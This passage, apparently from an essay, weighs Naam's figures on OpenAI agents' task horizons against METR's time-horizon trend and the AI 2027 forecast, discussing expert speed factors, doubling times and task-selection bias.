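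Part of this gap comes from how the tasks are timed. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this, and also that *AI 2027* used METR's definition and warned that real work could differ. If the full factor of ten applied at OpenAI, a 16-minute task there would be comparable to a 160-minute task on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. That would be close to Redwood Research's estimate that horizons on company work are a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. But ten is the upper end, so a larger gap probably remains.

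Even a large gap closes quickly if both measures keep growing exponentially. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at four months each. Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap was widening, because from June to October the length of task that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

This comparison may be flawed because METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas researchers choose what to give their agents. As agents improve, people give them vaguer and harder jobs, including some that would take an expert no longer than before, so success rates could stay flat even as the agents get better. To separate the effect of better agents from that of harder jobs, OpenAI would have to run its newer models on a fixed sample of old tasks.

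Naam's figures and METR's estimate of Anthropic also conflict less than they appear to. An agent that can be trusted alone for only 16 minutes may still save a researcher hours if she can check its work quickly and run many agents at once. METR was told that most of the speed-up comes from this kind of assistance. The short horizons are therefore stronger evidence against full automation of researchers being imminent than against the claim that AI has already made research faster. The horizons also come from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic, which Naam calls irresponsible for publishing so much less. Outsiders cannot compare the two kinds of evidence at the same company until Anthropic releases success rates for its own research tasks.
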